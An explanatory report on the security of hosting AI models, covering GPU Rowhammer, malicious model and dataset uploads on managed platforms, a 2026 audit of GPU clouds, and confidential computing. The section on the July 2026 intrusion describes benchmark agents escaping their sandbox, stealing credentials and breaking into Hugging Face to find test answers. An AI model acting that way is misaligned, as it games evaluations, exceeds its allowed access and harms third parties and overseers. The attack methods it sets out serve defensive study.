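NVIDIA's main advice has been to turn on ECC. After GPUHammer, it recommended this for several generations of workstation and data-centre GPUs, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. The advice was correct for the attacks that existed then, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and the company asked them to keep it secret until 25 August. NVIDIA published updated guidance that month, according to CyberInsider.

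ECC is still worth having on a vulnerable card. It repairs nearly all the flips, and an attacker who wants root has to spend days looking for rare combinations of flips instead of a minute looking for a single one. An operator can also watch for a sudden rise in repaired errors, but the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a triple flip looks like a successful repair. Ordinary users can read the count too, so attackers can use it to learn when a flip has occurred.

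The more fundamental defences need new hardware. Memory chips could count the activations of every row, so that decoys would no longer hide the important rows, and stronger ECC could repair several flips in a block. Hu and colleagues also suggest keeping page tables physically separate from users' data, or making their location harder to predict. NVIDIA might be able to do this in the driver for cards already in use, although it would have to account for the rows' irregular order.

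A customer can check for altered weights without the operator's help. Suppose the hospital firm moved its model to four A6000s, with 35 GB of weights on each. Each card can read about 768 GB per second, so reading all the weights to compute a checksum would take about 46 milliseconds. Running this check once a minute would use less than 0.1% of the cards' time and would detect a GPUHammer attack within a minute. It would miss GPUBreach's change to the matrix library unless the firm also checked the program code in GPU memory, and it would not detect an attacker who only copies the weights.

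## Managed AI platforms: uploaded models and datasets that run code

A managed AI platform stores customers' models and datasets, and runs, trains or displays them on request. Customers rent no machine and may need only an account, yet they can often run code on the operator's machines just by uploading a file. By contrast, the GPUBreach team had to find weak memory cells and steer page tables onto them before they could control a host.

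Security researchers have used such uploads on several platforms to gain access that could have exposed other customers' data. In July 2026, AI agents used the same method to break into the model-sharing company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.

### Why loading a model can run code

A model file has to store the model's weights and record which layer each one belongs to. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one of these instructions makes Python call a named function. An ordinary model file uses it to call a function that builds a table of weights from stored bytes. A malicious file names a different function, such as one that starts another program, and Python calls it during loading, before anyone has given the model any input.

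Python's own documentation warns about the danger, as the cloud security company Wiz pointed out in a 2024 study of Hugging Face. Attackers already exploit it. The security company Rapid7's report *From .pth to p0wned*, updated in July 2026, describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face with hidden commands that run when someone loads them.

A newer format called safetensors avoids the problem. It contains a list of names, shapes and positions, followed by the numbers, so the loader only has to copy numbers. By default, recent versions of PyTorch also block calls to functions that are not on an approved list. Neither measure helps on platforms whose service is to run a customer's whole program.

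Loading a dataset can also run code. Datasets often come with a configuration file that describes where the data are and how to read them, and an unsafe loader may execute part of that description as a command.

Platforms can scan uploads for dangerous instructions. At the time of the 2024 study, Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked suspicious ones, but still ran them if a user asked. Many legitimate models used pickle, so the company had to support it.

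### Whose credentials the code can use

A platform usually loads a customer's model in a worker, a container that the operator starts for the job. Malicious code in the model controls only that container at first. But the worker needs credentials to fetch files and store results. Programs on cloud servers commonly get them from a metadata service, an internal address that issues temporary credentials. The storage system checks the credentials but can't distinguish the platform's use of them from the attacker's.

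The damage therefore depends on which files the worker's credentials give access to. Suppose a platform keeps the models of 10,000 customers in one store. If every worker's credentials give access to the whole store, one malicious upload exposes every customer's models. If the credentials only give access to the folder of the customer whose job is running, and expire after an hour, the attacker gets only their own files. Restricting credentials this way is more work for the operator, who must issue new ones for each job and know in advance which files it needs.

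### Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP

Hugging Face also runs models for its users. Researchers at Wiz copied GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and altered its pickle file to give them a remote command line. They uploaded the result as a private model and asked the platform for a prediction, which made a worker load the file and run their code. They also built a version that answered ordinary questions normally but ran commands when it received a chosen keyword, so someone who only tried out the model would probably have noticed nothing.

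The worker was a container in a Kubernetes cluster on AWS. From there the team reached the metadata service of the server hosting it and used credentials from it to take on the server's role in the cluster. They could then list the cluster's containers and obtain secrets that would have let them gain further access.

Wiz wrote in its blog post that its team "could gain" access to other customers' models, but an entry in its incident database presents that access as achieved. The first account fits the evidence better, since the blog post shows the team obtaining secrets in a shared cluster but not opening another customer's model. Wiz recommended an AWS setting that keeps the metadata service's replies from reaching containers, and worked with Hugging Face to fix the weaknesses.

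The team found a second route of attack, through Spaces, where customers host small applications. A customer supplies instructions for building a container, and Hugging Face builds and runs it. The finished application was well isolated, but the build ran in a different environment connected to a registry that stored many customers' container images. The team could read and overwrite every image in it, so an attacker could have replaced another customer's application with a malicious version. Wiz proposed requiring authentication even for registries that only internal systems use.

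Replicate, another company that runs models for customers, accepts whole containers. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of the online security course Attacking Cloud Service Providers, describes how researchers from Wiz uploaded a malicious container. They had root inside it, but it held no credentials for the cluster. It did share a network with another container, which had an open connection to a queue of many customers' requests. The connection was unencrypted, so the researchers could insert their own messages into it to get results sent to themselves.

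This attack reached other customers without a container escape. It exposed their prompts and the models' answers, and let an attacker change the answers. If the hospital firm used such a platform, an attacker could replace a single dose in a discharge letter, which would be very hard to do with the voltage faults in *Lightning*. Encrypting the connection would have prevented the researchers from inserting messages. Giving each customer's container its own network would have hidden the connection from them.

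The same researchers got further on SAP AI Core, a platform from the German business software company SAP where customers submit training jobs containing their own code. The team got around the network restrictions on their job and found shared drives that held training data in folders labelled by customer. They also took control of the cluster through an administration service that required no password. According to Attacking Cloud Service Providers, the secrets stored there included customers' credentials for AWS, for SAP's HANA database and for Docker Hub, a public library of containers. An attacker could therefore have used one training job to get into customers' accounts with other companies. Requiring a password for the internal services would have made both discoveries much less useful.

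### Vertex AI: too many permissions within one project

The permissions of a platform's workers can also be dangerous within a single company. *ModeLeak*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. Google divides each customer's resources into projects. When a customer tunes a model, Google runs the job in a separate project that it manages, under an identity called a service agent.

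By default, this service agent could read, change and delete everything in the file storage of the customer's original project. It could also read all the project's tables in BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis. Anyone with permission to create tuning jobs could gain the same access by submitting one that contained their own code. The attacker might be a contractor who is only supposed to tune models, or someone who has stolen the contractor's password. If the hospital firm kept its patient records and experiments in one project, the contractor could read the records.

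The second attack began with a poisoned model that an employee might download from a public site and deploy. The model's code ran under an identity with read-only access, which was enough to copy every other model deployed in the project. These included fine-tuned language models that Google's web console did not let customers export, but whose files were in storage that the identity could read.

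For these language models, the stolen files were adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a base model. A common kind of adapter leaves a large table of weights unchanged and adds the product of two narrow ones. If the large table has *d* rows and *d* columns and the narrow ones are *r* numbers wide, the adapter's share of the original size is

2*dr* / *d*² = 2*r* / *d*.

With *d* = 8,192 and *r* = 16, this is 1/256. Such an adapter for a 140 GB model would take up about 0.55 GB. At the hospital firm's hypothetical limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief could copy it in about 7 minutes, compared with 31 hours for the full model. The base model is public, so the thief would need to steal only the adapter.

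Both attacks stayed within the researchers' own project, except that the first also let them download some of Google's internal software. The course chapter describes the second attack as stealing a competitor's model, but Palo Alto Networks refers only to models that other teams had deployed "in our project". The company's account is more reliable because its researchers carried out the attack. Google has since fixed both flaws.

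Attacking Cloud Service Providers reports that Unit 42 later found similar problems with AI agents on Vertex AI. A malicious agent could obtain the credentials of another service agent and use them to read all of the customer's storage in the project. Google recommends that customers replace this default identity with one of their own that has fewer permissions. On AWS, a tool for launching agents created a role so broad that one compromised agent could read and alter the customer's other agents, though this access also stayed within that customer's account.

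### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to find and exploit software flaws. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and their environment was not supposed to give them direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, agents began reaching the internet on 8 July through a flaw in an internal software package server. Several inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks.

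The agents approached Hugging Face as users of its site. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. On 11 July, agents began uploading datasets that Hugging Face's dataset service processed automatically. One dataset caused a worker to expose its own credentials, and a later one made a worker run the agents' commands.

OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 workers. The agents obtained root on at least one production server and administrator-level access to one cluster, although the report's detailed chronology describes the cluster access as read-only. In another cluster, they created a container with access to its host's files. OpenAI summarizes this as administrative and host-level access to multiple clusters, gained less than 13 hours after the agents first ran code on a worker. The agents also used stolen credentials to reach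 Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system, and to download four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related benchmark. They also read some operational records of searches and took a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The agents may have accessed so few datasets because they wanted only those, rather than because they couldn't open others.

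Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI-based monitoring and published a first account on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, so Hugging Face also changed its alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

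Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly published model, on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July. It connected this to Hugging Face the next day, when credentials in its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. It stopped the evaluation, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, an internal research prototype.

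### An adversary nobody sent

Hugging Face concluded that these agents were trying to cheat on a test, whereas most threat models assume an attacker who wants the victim's weights or data. OpenAI found that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Agents that could not solve a task seem to have looked for the answer elsewhere.

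A company therefore can't judge its risk only by asking who would want its data. Even if the hospital firm reasonably decides that no AI laboratory wants its discharge letters, an agent could read them while looking for something else if its credentials gave it access to both, and the patients would lose their privacy whether or not anyone intended it.

Intent may matter more in court. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that spread out of control across the early internet. He asks why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the law against computer intrusion.

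The agents also fit poorly into RAND's categories, which rank attackers by their people, time and money. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, counted roughly 700 agents that directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over 108 hours, or about 160 an hour, day and night. No person directed the agents, yet they found and used previously unknown flaws, which RAND's scale associates with well-funded groups. OpenAI warns companies not to assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction.

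But the agents benefited from familiar weaknesses as well as their own skill. They started with passwords that users had left in public. Once they controlled a worker, they obtained the underlying server's credentials from its metadata service, much as Wiz's researchers had done in 2024. The earlier fixes may not have covered dataset processing, where the agents entered, because Wiz had studied the services that run models and applications.

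### What these attacks need, compared with hardware attacks

Unlike many of the hardware attacks, the platform attacks required neither a shared GPU nor a particular type of GPU. Renting whole GPUs protects the hospital firm from many hostile neighbours, but it would not protect a model the firm had uploaded to a platform with overly broad credentials.

An attacker can also get more data with storage credentials than by reading GPU memory. Reading all the memory of an 80 GB GPU yields at most 80 GB, from whichever customers are using it at the time. Storage credentials can give access to the files of many customers, including those whose models aren't running. The credentials may also work from another machine until they expire or the operator replaces them, so ending the malicious job doesn't necessarily end the attack.

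The hospital firm is exposed even if it never uses a managed platform, because it downloaded its base model from the internet. If that model came as a pickle file, loading it could run a stranger's code next to the patient records. The firm should use a safetensors version if there is one. Otherwise, it should first load the file on a machine with no patient data, useful credentials or internet access, and convert the weights to safetensors there.

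An operator has to assume any upload may be hostile. Running each customer's job in its own virtual machine would make it harder for an attacker to take over the host, including through a container escape such as NVIDIAScape, which exploits a flaw in NVIDIA's container software. After the July intrusion, OpenAI required small virtual machines for all workloads in the research environment its agents had escaped from. But a virtual machine doesn't help if the credentials inside it open other customers' storage, because the attacker's code can use them without leaving the machine.

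## The 2026 audit of 25 GPU clouds

Companies that rent out GPU servers make some of the same mistakes as managed platforms. From April to July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested such companies for ClusterMAX, its ranking of GPU clouds. Most were "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in GPUs, unlike general clouds such as AWS. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis's testers saw information about other customers, gained root access to the systems running their own containers and, at one provider, used one of their own accounts to run code in another. They used only ordinary configuration mistakes and publicly known flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years.

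### How the team tested, and what it withheld

The team tested 32 clusters (groups of linked servers) from 25 providers in depth and looked more briefly at many others. A program first compared the software on each cluster with the oldest versions that fix the known flaws. The team also looked for configuration mistakes that a customer could find from inside the cluster, and interviewed providers and customers about things customers can't see, such as how providers manage firmware. The team began with version checks and later expanded them into full security audits, so the providers it tested first may have been tested less thoroughly.

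Nanos and colleagues call a design "bad" if a single mistake, such as a missed update, immediately exposes one tenant to another. A good design has a second barrier. The team demonstrated its most serious attack between two of its own accounts, but elsewhere it saw information belonging to banks, universities, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency.

The team privately told each provider what it had found and allowed 90 days for repairs. No deadline had passed when the article appeared on 30 August, though for the last tests, a deadline set at the end of July would not have expired until late October anyway. More reassuringly, the team says that in every case it either checked the repair itself or had the provider's written confirmation. When a provider was slow or hostile, the team told the provider's customers and investors about the problem.

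The article doesn't name the providers where attacks worked, so customers can't use it to avoid the worst ones and outsiders can't check the findings. It does name Microsoft's Azure for a lesser failing, an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum. Most of the detailed examples come from one or two providers each, which makes them good evidence that these failures occur in working clouds but weak evidence for the "most" in the title.

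SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it ranks providers on security and benefits when customers worry about it. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, state that clients' payments do not affect the firm's ratings. But the ratings are valuable to the companies that receive them. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, advertised its top rating in a Business Wire press release that quotes SemiAnalysis's chief executive. The individual findings are still believable, because providers repaired the faults and a software company involved in the most serious case has confirmed that case.

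### Containers as the only wall between tenants

Containers share the host's kernel, so an attacker can escape through a single flaw in the kernel or in one of the helper programs that set up containers as root. An attacker who takes over a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor.

NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266), which Wiz disclosed in July 2025, is a flaw in one of these helper programs, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Operators install the toolkit to let containers use GPUs. Just before a container starts, the toolkit runs a small program called a hook on the host, with root privileges. A container image, the package from which a container starts, includes settings meant for the programs inside it. The hook also applied some of these settings to itself, so a customer could use them to make it load code from the image. That code then ran as root outside the container.

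Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes this as a "three-line" escape in its title, and INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering, data disclosure and loss of service as possible effects. If the hospital firm ran its model in a container on the same host as the attacker's, someone with root on that host could copy the weights from disk and read the doctors' prompts.

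NVIDIA fixed the flaw by preventing customers' settings from reaching the hook. About a year later, the SemiAnalysis team built a harmless image that only recorded whether the hook had loaded the image's code. The test succeeded at several providers and gave the team root on the system beneath the container. That system was a virtual machine, and the team did not try to break out of it. The article's summary also lists escapes from virtual machines, but the article describes only container escapes in detail.

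A second barrier helps a great deal if the two fail independently. If an operator leaves a known hole in its container software 10% of the time and in its hypervisor 5% of the time, and the lapses are unrelated, both holes are open together only 0.5% of the time. In practice the lapses are probably related, since an operator that misses one update is likely to miss others. For example, one low-ranked provider had outdated versions of all four components in a comparison that Azure passed. One of the four was Docker, a common program for running containers, and the provider's version had a flaw that could give a malicious container root on the host.

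Only a few of the neoclouds tracked security bulletins automatically. Most of the others installed updates monthly or less often. On a 30-day cycle, a flaw that becomes public on a random day stays unpatched for 15 days on average. Attackers may need less time than that, because AI models can help turn a published description into a working attack. The SemiAnalysis team used openly published models for some of this work after commercial models refused, and it built its most serious demonstration in an afternoon.

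A few months later, attackers broke into NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest providers. The company announced on 6 December 2026 that they had used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver to breach containers at its Gwangju site and install malware. According to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), the company also found traces of outside communication involving some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor. The attackers had therefore reached the hypervisor, the barrier that remained intact in the SemiAnalysis tests.

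NHN Cloud logged the first attempt on 29 November and has not said which flaws the attackers used. NVIDIA had published five serious driver flaws on 30 September, so if the attackers used one of these, the operator had two months to install the fix. It is also unclear whether they took any data. According to the headline of *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026), the company says nobody stole any data, but ThreatRoundup reports only that the company has not confirmed a theft of personal data.

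### InfiniBand keys that were missing or wrong

Training a large model takes many servers, which exchange data over a fast private network. Many clusters use InfiniBand, a type of network developed for supercomputers. It lets one server write directly into the memory of another, including GPU memory, with little work for either CPU. Different tenants' servers often share one InfiniBand network, which the operator divides into partitions to keep the tenants separate.

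Each packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit marks the sender as a full or limited member. The network delivers a packet only if the sender and receiver belong to the same partition and at least one is a full member, so two limited members can't communicate.

This rule matters because the subnet manager, the software that controls the network, reaches every device through a default partition to which they all belong. NVIDIA advises operators to give each tenant a separate partition and to make all servers limited members of the default one. The servers can then use the default partition to reach the subnet manager but not one another. If an operator instead makes 532 endpoints full members, each can reach all the others, which allows 532 × 531 / 2 = 141,246 connections that should not exist.

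In one case the team saw exactly that number of hostnames and endpoints. The provider had created a partition for the team but left the default one open, and it had misconfigured the key that protects the network's directory. The names revealed other customers and some of the provider's internal partitions, and the team stopped there.

This finding seems to predate the 2026 audit. Nanos and colleagues say that a provider's marketing staff asked them twice in April 2026 to remove or reword a published sentence about visible endpoints. The staff argued that the sentence could harm the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. The test took place in November 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the date.

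At another provider, the team could find 80 machines on the network, although the team's own four servers could not complete a basic connection test with each other. The provider had made the servers full members of the default partition and had not set a management key, which stops anyone but the subnet manager from changing a device's settings. The missing key is potentially worse than exposing a list of names, because a tenant with root could try to reconfigure the network. The provider replied that the cluster was not yet ready for customers and that it had left out the key in its hurry to give the team machines. If that is true, the audit made the provider's service look worse than it normally is.

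The team did not read anyone's data over InfiniBand in either case. A tenant who can address another server still needs an additional key to write into its memory. But a list of hostnames would help a tenant find the victim, which is one of the harder parts of a side-channel attack.

These mistakes are probably common. In a 2026 announcement of ready-made security profiles, NVIDIA wrote that InfiniBand's security features "remain underutilized" because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet, the usual type of network. The new profiles gave NVIDIA a reason to stress the problem, but it also had a reason not to embarrass its customers. According to NVIDIA's security overview, the keys work as access tokens and play no part in encryption, which contradicts the announcement's description of tenants as "cryptographically" separated. Tenants that want their traffic to be unreadable therefore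 have to encrypt it.

The hospital firm's eight GPUs fit in one server, where NVLink connects them, so the firm can avoid the problem by asking the operator to disconnect that server from the InfiniBand network.

### One access key behind every customer's dashboard

Many providers give customers a web page with graphs of how their machines are running. At one provider, the SemiAnalysis team's page also showed a machine that belonged to another tenant. The provider corrected the page after the team reported this, but the team then found that all the measurements were in one database. The page read them with an access key that worked for every tenant, so only the choice of graphs on the page separated one customer's data from another's.

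With this key, the team could query the database directly and retrieve metrics and logs for all the provider's tenants, including banks, telephone companies, AI research institutions and the intelligence agency of the country where the test took place. The data showed how busy each GPU was, how full each customer's directories were and the names of each customer's projects. For some inference servers, the data also showed the number of requests and the delay before the first word of an answer.

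This data would give a spy many of the facts that the side-channel studies had to infer from tiny delays, without having to share the victim's server. The hospital firm's request counts, for example, would reveal when its hospitals were busy. The data doesn't include customers' models or prompts, but the exposure would be much worse if the firm's software wrote prompts into logs that the provider collected, since patient records could then appear in the same database. The provider could have prevented the leak by giving each tenant a separate key and having the database check it.

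Monitoring systems are also exposed at other companies. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, describes a flaw in the NVIDIA program that publishes GPU measurements. Hundreds of internet-reachable servers were vulnerable. An attacker learns nothing by crashing the monitoring, but the operator may then miss signs of other attacks, such as the rise in corrected memory errors that accompanies Rowhammer.

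### Shared Kubernetes control planes

The most serious case combined several faults at one provider. In Kubernetes, a group of programs called the control plane decides which server runs each container and records where each one is running. The provider used vCluster, an open-source program that gives each tenant what looks like a private control plane. It ran vCluster in Shared Nodes mode, in which all the servers belong to one underlying Kubernetes cluster and different tenants' containers can run on the same server.

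From its own account, the team could see the names of other tenants' workspaces and details of the physical servers, so it investigated further. The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date. The network rules did not properly block traffic between tenants, and anyone on the internet could reach the agent that starts and stops containers on each server. The team identified three possible ways to steal credentials and run code across tenants. It built one of these attacks, and the provider set up a second account so the team could demonstrate it without affecting a real customer.

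One real customer on the cluster was a well-known company that sells access to openly published language models, partly through the gateway OpenRouter. Its users had probably never heard of the GPU provider, but the security of their prompts depended on that provider's network rules. Nanos and colleagues warn that an attacker could also have changed the models' answers. Many programmers let AI agents run commands on their computers without approval. If such an agent got its answers through this cluster, a hostile tenant could put a command in an answer and the agent would run it. The team did not test this last step.

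The company behind vCluster replied on 10 September with *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). It confirms the findings and blames the provider for ignoring the documentation, which tells clouds with outside customers to use Private Nodes, a mode that gives each tenant its own servers. The company explains that a separate control plane lets a tenant manage its own software but can't stop a container escape on a server that two tenants share. It also says it helped the provider move to a safer design before the article appeared.

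The defence is fair under current advice, but the dates weaken it. Private Nodes became generally available only in August 2025. If the provider's software was more than two years old in mid-2026, it was probably installed before this option existed. vCluster also acknowledges that it designed the program in 2021 for departments within large companies, which have less reason to attack each other. CoreWeave used Shared Nodes for paying customers in its early service and later spent years building a replacement.

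The reply is also partly an advertisement. SemiAnalysis recommends Private Nodes by name in its criteria, and vCluster promotes its product to providers as a way to meet them. Both companies benefit if operators accept this standard. The technical advice is still sound, and an operator can follow it with other software.

### Network cards that trust the server's administrator

InfiniBand and vCluster came from settings where users had little reason to attack one another. Oracle, which rents out InfiniBand clusters, writes that InfiniBand was not designed for hostile tenants with root access. On a traditional supercomputer, one institution administers all the servers and users have limited rights, whereas each tenant of a bare-metal cloud has root access to a server and can control its network card.

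Oracle found, for example, that such a tenant can change the identification number on an InfiniBand card. If the tenant copies another customer's number, the subnet manager may disable both cards because it has no way to identify the genuine one. Oracle therefore records the numbers in the factory and gives the subnet manager a map of which card belongs at which port, so that it disconnects only the card with the copied number. Each device also has its own management key, which changes daily, and the cards accept only firmware with a valid signature. Oracle is describing its own service here, but its account shows how much work an operator has to do before strangers can share the network safely.

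The same mismatch is more direct in BlueField, NVIDIA's line of data processing units. A BlueField card is a small computer with its own processor, memory and Linux system. Operators use it to run the firewall and enforce the rules that separate tenants' networks. Because this software runs on the card instead of the server, a tenant with root on the server shouldn't be able to change it.

That depends on the card's mode. NVIDIA ships these cards in one of two modes, and its *Modes of Operation* describes both as "host-trusted", meaning that the server's administrator may control the card. NVIDIA's *Installation for DPU Mode* explains that a new card is set up for a trustworthy host, and that the buyer must disable a private link between the host and the card to protect the card. This default is reasonable for a company that runs its own data centre, where the same staff manage the servers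 and the cards. In a bare-metal cloud, the tenant administers the server, so the default lets the tenant control the card that the operator wants to use to restrain them.

NVIDIA also offers a zero-trust mode for this situation. It disables the link, restricts installing firmware from the server and, according to NVIDIA's manual, hides the card's hardware counters. An operator has to choose this mode and check that every card is using it. The SemiAnalysis team looked for the link at only a handful of providers and found it open on at least one server.

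Changes to a card can outlast the tenant who made them. Suppose a malicious tenant rents a bare server for a day, replaces the software on its BlueField card and returns the server. The operator erases the disks and reinstalls the operating system, but the replaced software remains in the card's own storage. If the hospital firm rents the server next, the earlier tenant's program handles all the traffic that passes through the card. Encryption would hide the contents of that traffic, but not its timing or destination. If the firm loaded its model over an unencrypted connection, the program could copy the weights or alter them in transit.

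The team did not modify any card, so this sequence is an inference from how the cards work. The inference is strong because NVIDIA's host-trusted mode explicitly allows the server to install a complete new system on the card. The sequence also qualifies NVIDIA's view that bare metal gives the best isolation, because a bare-metal tenant depends more on the operator to clean up after the previous tenant, who had root.

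NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning* describes a way to do this for BlueField-3 and later cards. The card's management controller keeps a clean copy of its start-up software and network firmware, and the card then loads a fresh operating system over the network. This is safe only if tenants cannot access the management controller. Nanos and colleagues found that some providers had left the network for their servers' management controllers open.

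### Stealing the operator's keys

A thief who obtains the operator's credentials gains the operator's access without breaking any barrier between tenants. The provider where 80 machines were visible confirmed that one of its own keys gave root access to every node of the cluster without a password. The article doesn't make clear whether the key also opened other customers' clusters. Such keys make it easier for staff to repair many machines, but one stolen laptop or dishonest employee would be enough to expose all of those machines.

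NVIDIA had to replace keys of this kind in October 2026. Its Brev platform gives developers access to rented GPU machines and sets up the keys for logging in to them over SSH, the standard method for controlling a remote server. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports unauthorised activity on the platform from 4 to 20 October. NVIDIA told customers that the intruders might have obtained the keys, and it installed new ones on the customers' machines. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the old ones.

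That finding is only mildly comforting, because a login with a stolen key looks much like a legitimate one. The intruders also had 16 days, enough to copy the hospital firm's weights about twelve times even with outgoing traffic limited to 10 megabits per second. HardverFokusz.hu's *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026) adds that NVIDIA did not publish how the attack worked or how far it went. It also cites a count by Wiz of nine AI platforms attacked that month.

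The hospital firm can reduce this risk by removing the operator's keys from its machines or by allowing logins only from addresses it controls. It could also require the operator's staff to ask for access each time, and give them a key that expires after an hour. The operator would then take longer to repair a fault at night, which is a problem for a service that hospitals use around the clock.

### What frontier laboratories demand

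According to Nanos and colleagues, the laboratories that build the most capable AI models refuse most of these arrangements. They rent bare-metal clusters and generally give the operator only read access to their systems. They also insist on zero-trust policies, under which a system checks every request, even those from inside the network. The article names no laboratory and quotes no contract, but the claim is plausible because the team interviews large customers and the laboratories spend enough to set conditions.

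These terms would have prevented the container escapes and the shared Kubernetes cluster. They would also have greatly reduced the danger of a key like the one that opened every node. But a bare-metal customer still shares the operator's network and may get a network card that an earlier tenant used, so it also has to ask about partition keys and card modes.

The hospital firm rents one server and can't dictate terms to its provider, but it can ask several providers the same questions and choose the one with the best answers. No contract can make read-only access a complete protection, because the operator's staff can still open the server, replace its firmware or start it from another disk. Someone who can read the server's memory can also steal the model without permission to change anything.

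## NVIDIA's confidential computing: shutting the cloud operator out

The operator of an ordinary server can take a customer's model without attacking anything, because running the server already gives it access. NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to remove that access while leaving the operator in charge of the machine. NVIDIA introduced it with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and continued it in its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300.

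### The operator's ordinary powers

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read all of a virtual machine's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that prompts, answers, KV caches and weights are all readable in that memory or on the connections to the GPU. The operator's staff can copy the virtual disk that holds the model file, or save a snapshot of the machine's disk, and sometimes its memory, to examine later. They can also replace the inference server with a version that saves every prompt, and the customer might not notice any of this.

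Those who might use these powers include intruders, employees, the firm itself and governments. Intruders are a proven danger. The attackers who broke into NHN Cloud in late 2026 reached a hypervisor, and the intruders on NVIDIA's Brev platform may have obtained login keys for customers' machines. The SemiAnalysis audit found that one provider's key gave root access to every node of a cluster without a password, which is evidence that employees could misuse their access, but not that any have.

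Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025) list cloud providers among the possible attackers on language models. Their main arguments are that the data is valuable and that some companies have banned their staff from using such models. Deliberate theft by the provider itself is probably the least likely case, because discovery could destroy its business, although a provider close to bankruptcy has less to lose.

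A government can force even an honest operator to hand over a customer's data. Since 2018, US law has allowed the authorities to demand data that American cloud companies store abroad, and a company may have to keep such a demand secret from its customer.

All these people would rely on the same access, so removing it hinders them all. But the defence depends on chips and signatures from NVIDIA and from Intel or AMD, and a government might be able to compel those companies too.

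### From a confidential virtual machine to a trusted GPU

NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on the main processor as well as the GPU. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines, each with its own temporary encryption key. A circuit on the processor chip encrypts data on the way to memory and decrypts it on the way back, so the host's hypervisor can copy the memory but gets only encrypted data. The hardware is also designed to detect attempts to alter or rearrange the contents. CloudVisor and HyperWall were designed for similar purposes, but TDX and SEV-SNP are features of processors that cloud operators can buy.

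This encryption doesn't cover the disk. Chrapek and colleagues note that customers using TDX have to encrypt their file systems themselves.

Next, the operator has to turn on the GPU's confidential mode, which takes effect when the GPU resets. Each piece of firmware must carry NVIDIA's signature, so the operator can't substitute its own. The GPU then sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and turns on a firewall on PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards.

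Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, measured how much this firewall hides by reading the H100's whole register space in about 4.2 million steps. About 8% of the reads returned a nonzero value in normal mode, but only 1,042, or 0.02%, did in confidential mode.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that confidential mode disables the performance counters and a debugging port. It also limits the baseboard management controller to general information about the card's health.

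Attestation gives the customer proof that the GPU is in this mode, so they don't have to take the operator's word for it. The main processor signs a measurement, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the software that started the virtual machine. The GPU signs a report containing 64 records of its firmware and settings. The GPU's signing key derives from a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture, and a chain of five certificates links that key to NVIDIA.

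A program inside the virtual machine checks the certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's published values. The program uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

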